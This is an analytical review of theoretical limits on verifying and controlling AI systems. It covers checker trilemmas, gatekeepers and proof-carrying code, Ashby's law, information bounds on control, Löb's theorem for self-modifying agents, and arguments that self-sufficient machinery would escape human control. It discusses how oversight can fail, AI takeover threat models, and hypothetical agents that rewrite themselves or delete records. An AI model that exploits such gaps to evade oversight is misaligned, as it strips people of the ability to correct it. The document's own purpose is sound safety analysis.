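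*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines such results into a trilemma. A checker for alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be any two of sound, complete and tractable (running in time polynomial in the size of the system), but not all three. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision cannot perform arbitrary computation, so the obstacle to checking them is NP-hardness, not undecidability.

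Part of the trilemma is worded more broadly than its supporting argument, which limits only checkers that see nothing but outputs. Agarwal considers a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input x is greater than a threshold θ, and counts it as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A checker that tests finitely many inputs may try none in that range and so fail to tell the two apart. But a checker that can read the classifier's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05.

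Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation, a fast method, computed a guaranteed range for the output from the range of the inputs. It certified the 0.5 minimum for regions covering up to 49% of the input square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

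Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but an exact check of such a small network would be easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at one of the region's corners. The network may also have violated the rule in places, since it was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid. The experiment illustrates how much one fast method gives up for speed, when a slower one could have settled the question.

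Großmann cautions that these hardness results all concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Yao replies that the worst case is the relevant one for advanced AI, because a capable system looks for edge cases and exploits them. This reply confuses the worst input for a given system with the worst system for a given checker. A proof of safety covers every input, including any that a hostile optimiser might find. The hardness results imply only that some systems are hard to prove safe, and developers who control the design can choose others. Yao's point is stronger when an AI system writes the programs to be checked, though a sound checker can reject any program it can't prove safe in the time allowed.

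### One finite system or all of them

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem elsewhere. The objection relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and sentences of first-order logic describe structures with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object".

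For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt, as a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A finite grid can fit this description if and only if M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts, and no procedure can confirm that M never halts for every such M. The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system is safe across all possible finite hardware.

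Melo and colleagues don't need such an algorithm. The company's agent runs on a particular server with a particular amount of memory, and they grant that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe. The undecidability comes from requiring one algorithm to cover systems of every finite size. Even then, safety is sometimes easy to prove. For example, a program written in a language with no means of deletion deletes nothing, however much memory the server has. The objection still matters to a company that wants to rely on an old certificate after changing the system, because a search of the old configuration doesn't cover the new one.

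The paper's point about computing time is a bigger problem for Melo and colleagues. Checking a single fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists. The paper compares this to chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10<sup>44</sup>) but too many to examine one by one.

### Lists that admit enough programs

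A company rarely needs the right verdict on every safe program. It needs to admit the programs on which its work depends and to refuse the dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 states when this is possible. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

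A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if some such A is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a procedure that eventually confirms every member of A is enough. The company might count as obligatory only report-building programs written from a fixed template, which is easy to recognise. If the company insists on admitting every safe program, then O equals P, so A must also equal P, and the earlier impossibility result applies again.

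Pérez-Acle gives several examples of gatekeepers already in use. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small extension programs through eBPF. A verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by its users, charges for each transaction's computation, which it measures in units called gas. The gas budget acts as a time limit, so questions about what a transaction will do become decidable, with the drawback described by Theorem 3.

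With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. The company could ask its agent for such proofs without trusting the agent, because a sound checker would reject a false one. The checker would still reject infinitely many safe programs for lack of a proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also recommends evidence specific to each case. It argues that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that can produce them. But this cannot hold for every rule, because a text search can confirm that a program contains no deletion command, no matter how complex the rest of it is.

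To measure how much a simple list gives up, Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a very small machine, with three, four or five states. Because the models are finite, an exact method could classify all of them, and the simple lists could be compared with the right answers. None of the lists ever admitted a forbidden model, but two of them rejected many permitted ones:

| Rule | What the simple list admits | Permitted models rejected, three states | Permitted models rejected, five states |
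|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Models with no forbidden action anywhere | 28.1% | 52.7% |
| Confidentiality | Models that never publish anything | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| Response | Models with no loops | None | None |

For models with three states, the safety list rejected about 520 of 1,850 safe models. Losses grew with model size because a larger model is more likely to contain a forbidden action, even one it never reaches. These lists were deliberately crude, and more careful methods can do much better. On all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language, Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled the safety question for 98.2% and were never wrong. For confidentiality, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known. A real company's loss would depend on the programs it needs, and the company can reduce that loss by having its agent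 write programs in a form the checker accepts.

### A computer that cannot send packets

All these gatekeepers inspect programs or limit how long they run, but a company can sometimes get a guarantee without doing either. For example, it may want a guarantee that a computer will never send a network packet. The computer has an ordinary processor, memory, disk, keyboard and screen, but no network card, radio or socket for a network cable. Apart from the limits of its memory, it can run any program that a networked computer can.

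The proof goes one step at a time. Before the first step, the computer has sent no packets. Each instruction can change only the contents of the processor, the memory or the disk, or what appears on the screen, and none of these parts can transmit a packet. So if the computer has sent no packets after k steps, it has sent none after k + 1. It therefore never sends one, whatever program it runs.

Suppose a program tries to send a packet once some computation M halts. On a networked computer, predicting for every M whether a packet leaves would require solving the halting problem. On the isolated computer, we know that no packet leaves, even if we don't know whether M halts. Rice's theorem doesn't apply there because it covers only non-trivial properties, and every program on that computer has the property of sending no packets.

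Theorem 3 doesn't apply either. Its proof needs a program that obtains the checker's verdict and then does the opposite, but here no program can perform the forbidden action. For this one rule, a checker that instantly approves every program is both sound and complete. Verification consists entirely of inspecting the hardware, and the work required doesn't depend on how clever or complicated the software is.

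If the company needs some communication, it can still use this approach by replacing the network card with a device that can send only ten fixed status messages. An engineer can then prove that every message comes from the list by verifying only the device, without examining the program that chooses the messages. Denying the coding agent permission to delete records works the same way.

Each such guarantee covers only the action that the interface prevents. If we ignore memory limits, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program on the isolated computer will ever display a particular word, and a person who reads the screen may act on what it shows. The proof also relies on a complete list of the computer's parts, so a wireless chip that the inspector overlooked or a network adapter that somebody plugged in later would invalidate it.

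## How information, variety and delay limit a controller

A computer without a network card can't send or receive packets over the network, even if nobody is watching it, but few of the company's other goals are so easy to secure. Keeping the servers running as the workload changes, for example, requires a controller, which is a person or system that observes what is happening and keeps making corrections. A controller can fail even if every program involved is simple and predictable, because it may have too little information, have too few ways to respond, or respond too late.

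### The control loop

Engineers describe this kind of control as a loop. Chin and colleagues divide it into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and decision-making in turn involves modelling, simulating and comparing. Suppose a supervising program has to stop the agent's jobs from filling up a disk:

| Step | What the supervising program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reads the disk usage once a minute | A job fills the disk in 20 seconds, between two readings |
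| Model | Estimates how fast each job is writing | Two different situations produce the same readings |
| Simulate | Projects the usage ten minutes ahead | A small error in the estimated speed grows with the length of the projection |
| Compare | Checks the projection against a limit of 90% | The limit ignores something important, such as which files are growing |
| Correct | Stops a job | The command arrives late, or leaves a file half written |

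Later steps can't recover information that an earlier step has lost. For example, a better projection won't reveal a job that the readings missed. But the next reading may reveal the mistake in time to fix it, which is the reason for using a loop. Landry and Ellen's argument that self-sustaining AI would escape control relies on errors building up faster than any loop can correct them.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

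In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published a law about how many responses a controller needs. Chin and colleagues paraphrase it as requiring a system to have enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it meets. The exact version is a counting argument, which assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the controller's response is the same.

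Suppose there are 64 kinds of disturbance and 8 possible responses, and the controller picks one response for each disturbance. At least one response must then serve for 8 or more disturbances, because if each served for at most 7, the responses would cover only 56. By the condition, those disturbances all lead to different outcomes, so at least 8 outcomes remain possible however well the controller chooses. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R possible outcomes.

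A server room's computers might give off any whole number of units of heat from 0 to 63, while its cooler can remove only multiples of 8, from 0 to 56. The best setting always leaves between 0 and 7 units, so there are 8 possible outcomes. The cooler would need 64 settings to leave exactly zero every time.

A coarse goal requires much less variety than an exact one. If anything below 8 units is harmless, the cooler with 8 settings gives the company enough control. If 32 outcomes are acceptable, the law requires only two responses.

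The condition can also fail. Suppose the agent can corrupt a database in 64 different ways, and the company responds to all of them by restoring the same backup. One response then produces the same outcome for all 64 disturbances. Anyone who uses Ashby's law to argue that people can't control an AI system must first show that no single response can handle many disturbances in this way.

### What a bit of information buys

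Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit on what a controller can achieve by observing. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x)

A system whose state is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 64 equally likely states has 6 bits. Open-loop control means acting without observing the system, and closed-loop control means observing it first. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

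ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C)

Here ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is the reduction in entropy with observation, ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction possible without observation, and I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller has gathered about the system's state. Each bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without observing the state, it cannot reduce the entropy, because the two states remain equally likely whether or not it flips. With a perfect sensor, it gains 1 bit of information and removes all the uncertainty by flipping the state only when it is 1.

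If the sensor is right 90% of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits. The controller flips the state whenever the sensor reads 1, so the system ends in state 0 with probability 0.9. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The controller has removed about 0.53 bits, the same amount the sensor supplied.

Calculating in bits gives the same answer for the server room as Ashby's law. If all 64 heat levels are equally likely, their entropy is 6 bits. Choosing among 8 cooler settings uses 3 bits of information about the heat, so at least 3 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to 8 equally likely outcomes.

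The bound covers a single action. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extends the analysis to repeated actions and finds that only new information reduces the entropy further, so the supervising program gains nothing by reading the same log entry twice. Touchette and Lloyd also consider chaotic systems, which generate uncertainty as they run because small differences grow. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty growing. After ten steps without a reading, the range of possible positions is 1,024 times as wide.

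As with Ashby's law, some actions need no information. If the controller in the two-state example can also set the state to 0, whatever it was before, it can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. This makes ΔH<sub>open</sub> in the bound larger. Touchette and Lloyd note that the controller in the original example needs information only because flipping never merges two states into one. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares open-loop control to a throttle or a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the vehicle is doing. The entropy of the controller and its surroundings must still rise by at least as much as the system's falls.

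Low entropy is also different from safety. A database that the agent has certainly destroyed has no entropy, while a healthy one that changes all day has a lot. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, but the company only needs to keep its database out of unsafe states and doesn't need to know which of a million safe states it is in.

### Must a controller contain a model?

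Roger Conant and Ashby made a more ambitious claim in the title of a 1970 paper, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is a controller that keeps something within acceptable bounds. If the claim were true in its ordinary sense, people would need a model of an advanced AI system before they could control it, and they might never be able to build that model.

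The theorem in the paper is weaker, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a simplified copy that can merge several states into one. The cooler, for example, treats every heat level from 8 to 15 alike.

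A cooler with two settings that had identical effects could choose between them at random and work just as well. Its behaviour would then not be a function of the heat level, so the theorem excludes it as needlessly complex. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state and that nothing happens at random. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

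Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, but they have to change what "having a model" means. They call a controller a good regulator if the controller and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combined states, never leave that set. An outside observer can then interpret each state of the controller as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. These beliefs change consistently as the controller receives new input.

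A doorstop meets this definition. It has only one state, so the observer attributes to it a single permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay there. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has a model in a much richer sense. Because their own theorem allows the model to be trivial, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model. Neither theorem sets a minimum for how much people must understand about an AI system to constrain it.

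### Devices that predict each other

Faster computers and better sensors would ease many of these difficulties, but the physicist David Wolpert has proved limits that hold even for a device with infinite computing power. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he represents any device that observes, predicts, remembers or controls with two functions. One gives the yes-or-no question the device is set up to answer, and the other gives its answer. The device can "infer" a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value.

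Suppose that Bob and Alice each have to answer a question at the same time:

- Bob's question is whether Alice is answering "yes".
- Alice's question is whether Bob is answering "no".

If Bob correctly answers "yes", then Alice is answering "yes", and she is wrong because Bob isn't answering "no". If Bob correctly answers "no", then Alice is answering "no", and she is wrong because Bob is answering "no". So they can't both be right, however clever they are. Wolpert proves more generally that no two devices can each infer the other if the way one is set up never limits how the other can be set up.

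The same reasoning applies to control. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* concludes that no device can take a desired value for any feature of the universe and infallibly produce it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) also includes control devices in the framework of questions and answers.

This rules out a universal controller, but it has little bearing on the company's customer records. Wolpert describes the argument as a physical version of the liar paradox, and Bob and Alice fail on questions about their own answers. Whether the records survive need not be such a question. One device can also still predict another perfectly, provided that the second can't do the same in return. The result is more relevant to an overseer who tries to foresee everything an agent will do while the agent tries to foresee the overseer's verdicts, since no design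 can guarantee that both succeed. The theorem limits a superintelligence as much as it limits people, so the agent has no special advantage here.

### The slow CEO

A controller with good information and plenty of possible responses can still act too late. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The room will freeze and overheat between measurements, however powerful the heater is. They call the capacity this thermostat lacks "temporal variety".

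The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes speed central to his case that people could not control superintelligent AI. *Control Inversion* (2025) compares people to a CEO whose rapidly expanding company runs 50 times faster than the CEO does. During the CEO's eight-hour working day, 400 hours pass at the company, equivalent to ten ordinary working weeks. During a two-week holiday, nearly two years pass. By the time the CEO has read a report and replied, the staff may have finished the project and started on something else.

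Aguirre argues that limited communication, the difference in speed and diverging goals together make the CEO's control tenuous at best. He says meaningful control of an AI system requires that people can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed threatens some of these abilities more than others. The CEO can override a decision only after hearing about it and before the staff carry it out, but can set a boundary by writing a rule once and having the company's bank enforce it on every payment.

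An AI's good intentions would not remove the difficulty. In another essay, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern that can answer one question a week. The AI would have to make most decisions alone, so the fern probably would not be in control.

One objection is that people already rely on machines much faster than themselves. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists the counterargument that people don't generally lose power by owning far superior software, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. Anti-lock brakes react faster than any driver, but the driver still chooses where to go. This is good evidence that a slow person can direct a fast machine with a fixed task, but weaker evidence about the CEO's company, which keeps expanding and taking on new projects.

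Developers could also reduce the speed difference by running an AI system more slowly. A commenter on *AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results* suggested training agents on simple games, such as a continuous version of Pong, at widely different speed ratios to measure how much the ratio matters. Such experiments would replace the assumed factor of fifty with data, though only for games. Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by gradually expanding the capabilities of formally verified systems, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

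### What a controller can ignore

In 2025 HorizonOmega listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. Sandberg has asked about theoretical limits, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" These results do for the server room, because an engineer can count the heat levels and the settings and work out whether the cooler is good enough. For an AI system that acts across a whole economy, nobody has a list of the possible disturbances, the available responses or the acceptable outcomes. Ashby's law and Touchette and Lloyd's bound still hold, but without those lists we can't use them to work out whether people would keep control.

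Information, variety and delay matter less if the controller doesn't have to react to each disturbance. A wall keeps people out without any information about who is pushing against it. If the agent's account can't write to the customer records, that protection works equally well against a slow agent and one fifty times faster. In both cases, many different disturbances lead to the same outcome, so Ashby's condition fails and open-loop control is enough.

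A limit of this kind can also make delay tolerable. Suppose the database software lets the agent change at most 100 records an hour, and an engineer inspects the changes once a day. In the worst case, the engineer finds 2,400 bad records and restores them from a backup. A faster or cleverer agent couldn't exceed that number as long as the limit holds. The engineer needs a reliable limit and a backup that the agent can't reach, but doesn't need a model of the agent.

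Restricting an agent in this way also reduces what it can do. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between controlling a subordinate system and leaving it enough variety to deal with the unexpected. In their example, a delivery company rarely wants to give its drivers unlimited discretion, but drivers who could never leave the planned route would be stuck when a road closed. Likewise, an agent that can change only 100 records an hour can't fix 100,000 faulty records overnight.

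Fixed restrictions also work best for goals that stay the same whatever happens, such as keeping the records intact. If the company wants its agent to negotiate with suppliers, the right action depends on the prices, the contracts and what the suppliers offer. A spending limit caps the loss from a bad deal but can't make the agent choose a good one. To choose well, the agent has to adapt its actions to the circumstances, and anyone who wants to correct its choices needs enough information about those circumstances before the deal is signed.

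## Systems that modify, replace or reproduce themselves

A permission setting or a spending limit applies to the agent a company has today. If the agent can rewrite its own program, or build a successor to take over its work, the company also needs guarantees about programs that nobody has written yet. Logicians have found obstacles to proving that a successor is trustworthy. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a different, evolutionary argument about machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without people.

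### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. The case for approval looks simple:

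1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

An engineer who trusts T accepts step 2 without hesitation, but the agent has to prove it from T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it generally can't. His theorem covers any T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. For every statement φ:

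If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only when it already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent T of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T doesn't prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so "φ is false" contradicts T, and T therefore proves φ.

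The agent could still approve the successor if it had already proved safe every action the successor might take, but that would mean doing all the successor's thinking in advance, which would leave little reason to build it. The agent could also build a successor with weaker axioms. If T<sub>1</sub> is T plus the axiom that everything T proves about safety is true, an agent using T<sub>1</sub> can trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can't trust another that uses T. Adding ten such axioms, one on top of another, allows ten generations of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but regarded them as only a partial answer.

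Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, but a version of Löb's theorem holds for such proofs too. The theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or cheat, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, so both copies cooperate.

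T may still be perfectly reliable and every successor safe, but an agent that requires a proof of this in T won't find one.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value doesn't need a proof before it acts. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch some positive results. In the paper's model, an agent modifies itself by fixing in advance how it will respond to a later observation. For example, the coding agent might write a rule today to delete old logs whenever the disk is full, or it might leave that decision until the disk fills up. An agent that trusts its later self expects no gain from writing the rule.

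The agents that Demski and colleagues study follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. One version chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. It is easy to prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself if results depend only on behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so both plans have the same value. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and has no later decision to trust. They want results that satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict.

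The other version makes one decision at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a green or red button twice and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be green with probability q, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) dollars from red, so it chooses red whenever q is below one third. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both presses together.

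Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. They prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification, even though it knows only the rule it will use to decide later, not what it will choose. The proof requires that each modification change only one later response and not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe" and say that tiling theorems are a long way from being a source of practical advice.

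Even a much better theorem of this kind would protect the company's records only if the agent's aims already protected them, because an agent with bad aims would have the same reason to keep those aims. The results also assume that the agent judges each change by its present aims. If it judged a change by the aims it would have afterwards, it could do very well by giving itself an aim that is easier to achieve.

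### Will safety survive the next change?

Löb's theorem concerns what an agent can prove about its successor. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita asks whether any outside procedure could determine if a system will still be safe after its next self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns the text of any program x into the text of its next version, Φ(x). The paper assumes that the new version's behavior depends only on the old version's behavior, not on how the old version's code is written.

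Suppose "safe" means that a program answers every request, so a program that runs forever in silence is unsafe. Suppose also that the silent program's next version is unsafe, and that some program q is safe now but unsafe after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status, using a program that silently runs a computation M and then behaves like q if M halts:

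- If M halts, the program is safe now and unsafe after the change.
- If M never halts, the program is unsafe both before and after, so its status stays the same.

A procedure that could always tell whether a program's status will stay the same would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change. The theorem doesn't establish that, because its cases are hard only while we don't know whether the program is safe now. Once we know that it is, we also know that M halted and that the next version is unsafe. The same is true of the paper's own example, in which Φ turns every program into one that answers only the input 0, so every program that is currently safe becomes unsafe.

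A different example does show that knowing a system is safe today isn't always enough to predict whether its successor will be. Suppose the current version only prints the text of a program M, so it deletes nothing, and the next version will run M and then delete the customer records. The next version is safe if and only if M never halts, and no procedure can decide this for every M.

### A gate that demands proof

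Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which the paper calls narrow. Proof-carrying code, applied to the agent's own successors, shows that this is wrong. The company puts a gate outside the agent's reach to check each new version before installation. Let P be the property of never sending the database a command to delete. Then:

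1. Version 0 has P, because the company's engineers have proved it.
2. The gate accepts version n + 1 only with a valid proof from T that it has P.
3. If T proves only true statements and the gate works, every version has P.

The versions can keep changing forever, and nobody has to predict what they will be. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the company assumes that T is reliable and no version has to prove it. The obstacle returns if the agent tries to replace the gate with a faster one, since T can't prove that everything the new gate approves is true. But T may be able to prove that the new gate approves a version only when a valid proof from T exists. If that was the company's reason for trusting the old gate, it can trust the new one too.

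Gumbau Mezquita anticipates part of this, and accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which would limit self-improvement somewhat. Gumbau Mezquita also considers requiring proofs, but objects that nothing guarantees that checking will succeed in general. That is true, but the company would lose only some safe upgrades, perhaps many. Calling every gated system "narrow" wouldn't save the claim either, because such a system could still learn any subject and run any program its permissions allow.

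The paper's argument about timing is stronger. If a new version starts work before the check has finished, it operates without a certificate until then, which may be a very long time. The company can avoid this by running the old version until the check is complete, but waiting may put it at a serious disadvantage against competitors who don't.

Another of the paper's theorems concerns chains of supervision, in which a second AI system checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and self-modifying, so nobody can certify that it will keep supervising correctly. Each supervisor therefore needs another above it, and the top supervisor in any finite chain is uncertified.

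A proof checker doesn't need to be as general as the system it checks. It only has to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it needn't modify itself. The chain of verifiers can therefore end at a small, fixed program that people have examined by hand. They still have to trust their examination, the axioms and the hardware, but none of these needs a more capable machine to check it. The regress is a problem for a company that relies on one learning system's judgement to approve another and keeps upgrading both.

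### How many improvements can a gate accept?

Many of the changes that developers make to AI systems come without proofs, and a gate might instead estimate from test results whether each change is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate could allow unlimited improvement while keeping the total risk bounded. Let δ<sub>n</sub> be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPR<sub>n</sub> (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts a safe, useful one. Scrivens requires that

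Σ δ<sub>n</sub> < ∞ and Σ TPR<sub>n</sub> = ∞

The first condition bounds the total risk, and the second lets the expected number of accepted improvements grow without limit.

A gate that sorts changes into safe and unsafe can't meet both conditions if the two kinds overlap in the evidence it uses and δ<sub>n</sub> falls like 1/n<sup>p</sup> with p above 1. Some safe changes look just like unsafe ones, so a gate that accepts almost no unsafe changes must also reject almost all the safe ones. Scrivens proves that TPR<sub>n</sub> is at most C·δ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>, where C and β are constants that depend on the overlap. For example, if C = 10, β = 3/4 and δ<sub>n</sub> = 0.01/n<sup>2</sup>, the total risk is at most about 1.6%, but even if someone proposes a good change at every step forever, the gate will accept, on average, fewer than one in total.

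This counts improvements without measuring their size, so a few very large ones might still make a system far more capable. The limit also doesn't apply to gates that rely on proof, as Scrivens shows in a companion paper. Suppose a neural network currently satisfies a safety condition with some margin, and a mathematical bound limits how fast its behaviour can change as its weights change. Then all weights within a certain distance of the current ones, forming a ball around them, are also safe. The gate can accept any change that stays inside this ball, then calculate a new ball around the new weights and repeat the process.

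Scrivens reports no false acceptances in tests with 84 to 17,408 adjustable numbers. On a simulated robot arm, chains of such balls improved performance, and no unsafe change was accepted. During fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, 42 successive balls moved the weights 234 times the radius of a single ball, with no detected violations. This is good evidence that a checked system can keep learning. However, it covers only safety conditions that someone can state as a margin, and a run of 42 steps is very short compared with the centuries that Ellen and Landry consider.

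### Machinery that needs no people

Ellen and Landry's argument concerns "self-sufficient learning machinery" and doesn't depend on proofs about programs. Such machinery consists of connected artificial components that keep learning from their surroundings and can operate, maintain and replace themselves without people or other living things. Remmelt Ellen's wiki entry uses the term "fully autonomous AI" for this. The company's agent is far from fully autonomous in this sense, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. A closer example would be an economy in which machines ran every mine, chemical plant, chip factory and power station. Ellen counts such machinery as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that humans need to survive, which in practice means for hundreds of years.

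Ellen makes two claims about such machinery. The weaker claim is that its effects can't be contained, so nobody can soundly guarantee that its chance of wiping out humanity will stay below any reasonable limit. The stronger claim is that this chance approaches certainty over time. The weaker claim could be true even if the machinery never harmed anyone.

Ellen's case for the weaker claim has four main premises:

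1. Machinery stays safe only if something detects its harmful effects and corrects them, through a control loop.
2. Sensors and models can follow only a tiny part of the effects that the components have on the world.
3. Small effects that nobody follows can grow into large ones.
4. The machinery keeps learning new code and replacing hardware, so its parts come to work in ways that the original safeguards didn't anticipate.

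The stronger claim adds four more:

5. Components wear out, so the machinery must keep producing new ones.
6. Components whose effects help them to last or to be copied become more common, whether or not any system planned those effects.
7. The conditions that favour artificial components differ from those that humans need. Silicon melts above 1,400 °C, for instance, while people need something near room temperature.
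8. Control can't cancel this selection, because selection works through every physical effect and control only through the effects that someone measures.

Ellen calls the result "substrate-needs convergence". The machinery could cause harm without any intent to, just as small dinosaurs evolved feathers without intending to fly. Landry estimates that selection among the components would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, since machines can copy code exactly, build new parts within months and reuse existing functions.

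### Objections and replies

Readers of Ellen's online essay on the argument challenged premise 8 most strongly. One objected that intelligent beings often restrain themselves for generations. Parents teach children to use the toilet, and most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although they could. The reader suggested that designers might give machines a similar aversion to damaging the Earth, backed by many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, and that cows and people need much the same environment. Ellen also argued that almost every part of the machine population would have to show restraint, whereas a few people who eat beef don't endanger the rest. Redundant safeguards work in aircraft, in Ellen's view, because engineers know what the software has to do, but learning machinery will come to do things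 that nobody has specified.

Another reader suggested that an aligned AI could design successors with enough error correction to preserve their aims. This suggestion deserves weight because selection needs variants that get copied, and exact copying removes them. Ellen replied that error correction can repair a flipped bit but can't recognise a new kind of fault in what a system has learned. That is a good answer for the parts that learn, but a weaker one for a fixed part that limits where the others may build. Ellen still needs to show that such a part would also fail.

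Some people expect AI to spare us because it depends on us for electricity and other things. Ellen replies that this protection ends when the dependence does, and that the argument is about what happens afterwards. This seems right, but while the machines depend on people, people can still decide whether to make them self-sufficient.

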